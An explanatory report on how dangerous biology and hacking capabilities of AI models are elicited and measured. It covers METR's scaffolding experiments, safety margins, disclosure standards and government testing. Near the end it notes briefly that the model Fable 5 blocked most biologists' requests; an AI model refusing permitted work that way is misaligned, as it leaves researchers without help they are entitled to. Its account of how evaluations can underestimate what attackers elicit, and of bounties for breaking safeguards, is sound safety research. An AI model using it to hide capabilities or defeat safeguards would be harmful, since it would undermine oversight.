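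A more ambitious proposal, made before the Active Site trial, would give each participant $50,000 and a secure laboratory like one someone might set up in a garage. Half would have AI mentors and half only the internet. They would have three months to find a procedure, buy the equipment and make a relatively harmless virus, and anyone who succeeded would win a large prize. Experts could supervise, and a trusted team could do the riskiest parts separately.

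The prize would give people a reason to learn how to get good help from the model, which volunteers in an ordinary trial may lack. Participants would also have to complete the whole process instead of separate tasks. But the grants alone would cost $7.65 million for a trial the size of Active Site's, four times what that whole trial cost. The organisers would have to agree in advance on how to interpret the results. If 5% of people with AI succeeded, some experts would be alarmed and others reassured. If most people in both groups succeeded, that would be alarming too, but restricting AI would do little to reduce the danger.

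Elicitation bounties, which pay people to improve a model's performance, would be cheaper. OpenAI has a $50,000 biology programme, but Hindustan Times reports that it pays people to break the company's safeguards. A developer could offer a similar prize to whoever raises a model's score most on harmless laboratory tasks, as Palisade did for hacking. The contest would also supply the rival team that METR wants. The organisers would need to vet the entrants and keep the winning methods private, since a scaffold that works well with harmless organisms may also work with dangerous ones.

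### How large should a safety margin be?

Even after thorough testing, a determined attacker may elicit more capability than testers did. Evaluators can allow for this missed capability by adding a safety margin. METR ran experiments in 2024 to estimate how large that margin should be.

METR gave GPT-4 agents 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, web research and science questions. It compared the model before and after OpenAI's post-training, then tried to improve its performance with better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step.

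| Setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, simple scaffold | 5% (±2) |
| GPT-4 after post-training, simple scaffold | 30% (±6) |
| GPT-4 after post-training, METR's best scaffold | 38% (±6) |

OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own work added eight points, which was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that making a model much more capable isn't easy once its developer has competently trained it to work as an agent.

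That suggests a margin of about eight points for similar tasks, but a cautious evaluator would use more. If the last two results were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points. METR also had only limited fine-tuning access to the model, so someone with the weights might have achieved more. But METR chose tasks it expected to be neither trivial nor impossible for these agents, which may have made the gains look larger than they would on a wider range of tasks.

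In a field that a developer has neglected, the margin may need to be larger. METR says that dangerous capabilities may be further from the tasks OpenAI had optimised for, which would leave more room for easy gains. The extreme case is the model with no post-training, which scored 33 points below METR's best result. A 33-point margin is probably too large for biology today, because developers train every major model heavily as an agent and some of that training carries over. A reasonable margin for biology could be anywhere between the smaller margin above and 33 points.

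Davidson and colleagues measured improvements in a different way. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. If a model trained with an amount of compute C reaches a score that would otherwise take C′, then

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. AISI quotes this as a five- to twentyfold gain. The data came from other people's papers, and many of the figures are lower bounds. Some of the techniques, such as having a model reason step by step, are now part of ordinary training, so the gains that remain are probably smaller in fields where developers have worked hard.

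The averages also hide big differences between tasks. Training a model on human feedback improved instruction following by as much as a more than 3,900-fold increase in compute would, but gave no gain on many other language tests. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text, then taking the most common of several answers, was worth a more than 2,000-fold increase in compute on two mathematics tests and a more than sixfold increase on two broader science tests.

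Even the same compute-equivalent gain can mean different margins on different tests. Suppose each doubling of training compute adds six points on a hacking test and two on a biology test. A fivefold gain (about 2.3 doublings) would add about 14 points in hacking and five in biology. A twentyfold gain would add about 26 and nine.

A single margin for every field is therefore likely to be wrong in most of them. Eight points may be too few for a neglected capability, while 33 would push many harmless models over a threshold, and the developer might soon ignore the margin. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", applying safeguards at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous. A buffer of the same size in every field has the same problem.

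### A margin for each field

Testers can estimate a margin from how fast the score is still rising when they stop. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, raised token budgets on five tests outside hacking. The table shows the average rise in scores when budgets went beyond the largest in common use.

| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain in points |
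|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The usual budgets for the two programming tests are already large, and testing with them misses very little. But HealthBench shows that a small budget isn't always a problem, so testers have to measure the effect of budget in each field. None of the five tests involves coaching someone in a laboratory.

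McFadyen and colleagues also measured how fast each score was rising at the limit. If y(B) is the score with the full budget B, the slope is

g = [y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The slope is the number of points the model would gain from ten times as many tokens if the trend continued. A model that scores 50% with 5 million tokens and 53% with 10 million has a slope of about 10. If an attacker could afford 100 million tokens, the margin for extra computation would be about 10 points.

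Even if more of one kind of effort doesn't improve a model's score, another kind might. On HealthBench, extra tokens added almost nothing, but letting models submit several answers and counting the best one raised the success rate by about 14 points. To benefit from this, someone has to recognise the best answer, and models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. An expert could probably tell good answers from worse ones more often than a novice could.

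Testers could apply the same idea to their own work on prompts, tools and scaffolds. What follows is an original suggestion that nobody has tested on real models. They would save the score halfway through their work and again at the end, then assume that an attacker's extra effort would keep raising it at the same rate:

margin = (final score − halfway score) × (attacker's extra effort ÷ half the testers' effort)

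In the earlier invented example, testers spent two units of effort and an attacker added five, so evaluators multiply the rise from the testers' second unit by five. The next table compares the resulting margins with the true gaps.

| Case | Halfway score | Final score | Estimated margin | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 76.4 | 76.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Biology | 36.1 | 40.3 | 20.9 | 15.6 |
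| Biology, with a low ceiling | 39.4 | 40.2 | 4.1 | 1.2 |

The estimates are somewhat too high because the curves flatten, but overestimating is a fairly safe error. The estimates also distinguish between the two biology cases.

Real results would be noisier. On a test with 60 questions, one more correct answer adds 1.7 points to the final score and more than eight points to the margin. Evaluators would need larger tests or repeated runs, and should report a range. The method also fails when every score is zero, or when performance jumps only after somebody fixes the weakest step in a long task. A margin of zero would then be badly misleading, so evaluators should set a minimum margin.

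Testers could choose that minimum by running last year's model with this year's scaffolds and tools and measuring how much its score rises in each field. If the biology score rises by 12 points and the allowance was five, the next allowance should be larger. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) points out that better measurement would reduce the need for large margins.

### Using a well-trained field as a bound

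Another shortcut, taken from the online debate about hidden ability, is to treat performance in a well-trained field as an upper bound for a neglected one. This requires no time from biologists, and it seems cautious if skills in different fields rise together. METR notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across fields.

The correlation between models' hacking and biology scores can't show how much the tests miss. If tests understated every model's biology ability by 15 points, the correlation would be exactly as strong as if they missed nothing. The comparison is more useful for finding outliers. If one model scores far lower in biology than others with similar hacking scores, testers should look for a bug or an unusual number of refusals.

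The bound fails if a model is better in the neglected field, as ChatGPT agent may have been in 2025. Anyone who used its lower hacking rating as the limit on its biology ability would have decided that the biology safeguards were unnecessary. The bound also doesn't rule out any biology rating for Astra, because OpenAI rates it Critical in hacking, which is the highest level.

Evaluators can set a better upper bound by testing a closely related skill. A model that can't work out what went wrong in an experiment from an expert's clear description is unlikely to do so from a beginner's vague one. Developers already train models to troubleshoot for experts, so a low score on that skill, after thorough elicitation, would be good evidence that the model is also bad at coaching beginners. However, the best models already do well on some troubleshooting tests, and a high score doesn't set a useful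 limit on coaching ability.

### What developers should disclose

Outsiders can't compare hacking and biology results unless developers disclose their testing methods. A good scaffold in one field and a poor one in the other would distort the comparison. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) describes this problem for models tested by different teams.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Under the standard, developers would list the elicitation methods they used in each test, but would get full credit only if they also described the prompts, any fine-tuning and the limits on time or tokens. The paper's sample text describes eight weeks of elicitation work by six researchers, plus 12 extra hours on a test where the model often refused.

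They also recommend publishing results under different conditions. In their invented example, a model scores 47.3% with the standard setup, 52.6% with a better scaffold, and 63.7% with that scaffold, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. A reader who saw only the first score would not know that the model could reach the other two.

Developers were well short of this standard in spring 2025. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports covered in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* omitted elicitation details and never stated concretely what results would overturn their conclusions. The format of a test could also hide most of the improvement from one model to the next. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which each question had one correct choice, and both o1 and o3 scored 59%. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends,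 o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

The standard covers only chemistry and biology, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking. The next table, which is original to this report, combines their ideas and METR's with the margins described above. The comparison works only if developers publish the same details for every field.

| What to disclose for each field | What readers could learn |
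|---|---|
| Staff hours spent on elicitation, and the staff's expertise | Whether one field got much less work |
| Specialised training, including training for products | How much the developer had done before the test began |
| Scaffold, tools, number of attempts and token budget | Whether an attacker could easily do more |
| Scores at half and full effort | Whether performance was still rising |
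| Scores with and without refusals | How much of a low score comes from safeguards |
| The number of spurious, real and tradeoff failures | Whether simple faults still hold the score down |
| The attacker's assumed skills and budget | Whether the testers prepared for a realistic threat |
| The safety margin, and the score that would change the rating | How much missed capability the decision can tolerate |

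Hours spent on elicitation are a crude measure, since a good engineer may achieve more in a day than a weak team does in a month, but they would still reveal a large imbalance. Readers also need scores both with and without safeguards, because removing safeguards can damage a model. McCaslin and colleagues note that one OpenAI model did better on two chemistry and biology tests with its safeguards than without them.

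### The hazards of elicitation

Elicitation research can create the capability it is meant to measure. Testers who train a model to be good at a dangerous task make it more dangerous, and someone could steal it. A good scaffold is even easier to copy. Song and colleagues warn that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share, although they think rival companies and countries could usefully exchange other testing research.

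A report adds to the risk if it explains which technique worked. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the report, showing them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publishing that body's statement that the testing was adequate. Most details in the table above, such as hours and budgets, would be of little help to an attacker.

Elicitation also takes up the time of virologists and other specialists who could be developing vaccines or improving disease surveillance. Testers can save the specialists' time by stopping when further elicitation couldn't change a decision. For example, if a developer already treats a model as High, the specialists would do more good on the tests for Critical.

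Testers can reduce the danger by starting with harmless tasks. They would train a model on the dangerous task only if the safer tests left an important decision in doubt. They would do this in a secure facility and delete the trained version afterwards. Sometimes it would be better to skip the experiment and apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution. That choice has a downside too, as biologists found when Fable 5 blocked most of their requests.

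### Testing inside government

Government institutes are well suited to run tests that are too sensitive to publish. They can bring in people with security clearance, compare models from rival companies under the same conditions, and use classified information about threat actors. They also have no product to sell, although a government may be reluctant to offend AI companies it wants to attract.

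The UK's AI Security Institute already does some of this work and has a team of virologists and machine-learning researchers. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes a study that included testing in a real laboratory. The study found that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had AI models as when they had only the internet. This doesn't contradict the Active Site result, because someone who can write a feasible plan may still be unable to make the virus.

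In 2026, the UK also announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in support from OpenAI and Anthropic. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* describes the lab as an independent non-profit that will start by working to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The article does not mention testing models for dangerous capabilities. Hindustan Times says the lab will also work to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, which could include such tests, but Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reported that further details of the lab's remit had yet to emerge.

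If the lab did take on testing, its access to the companies' best models and to working biologists would be valuable, but it would be judging two companies that supply much of its support, mostly as computing power and free use of their models. The AI Security Institute seems better placed to lead the evaluations, and the same funding package gives it another £120 million. The new lab could supply harmless laboratory tasks and people who know how scientists get good results from these models.
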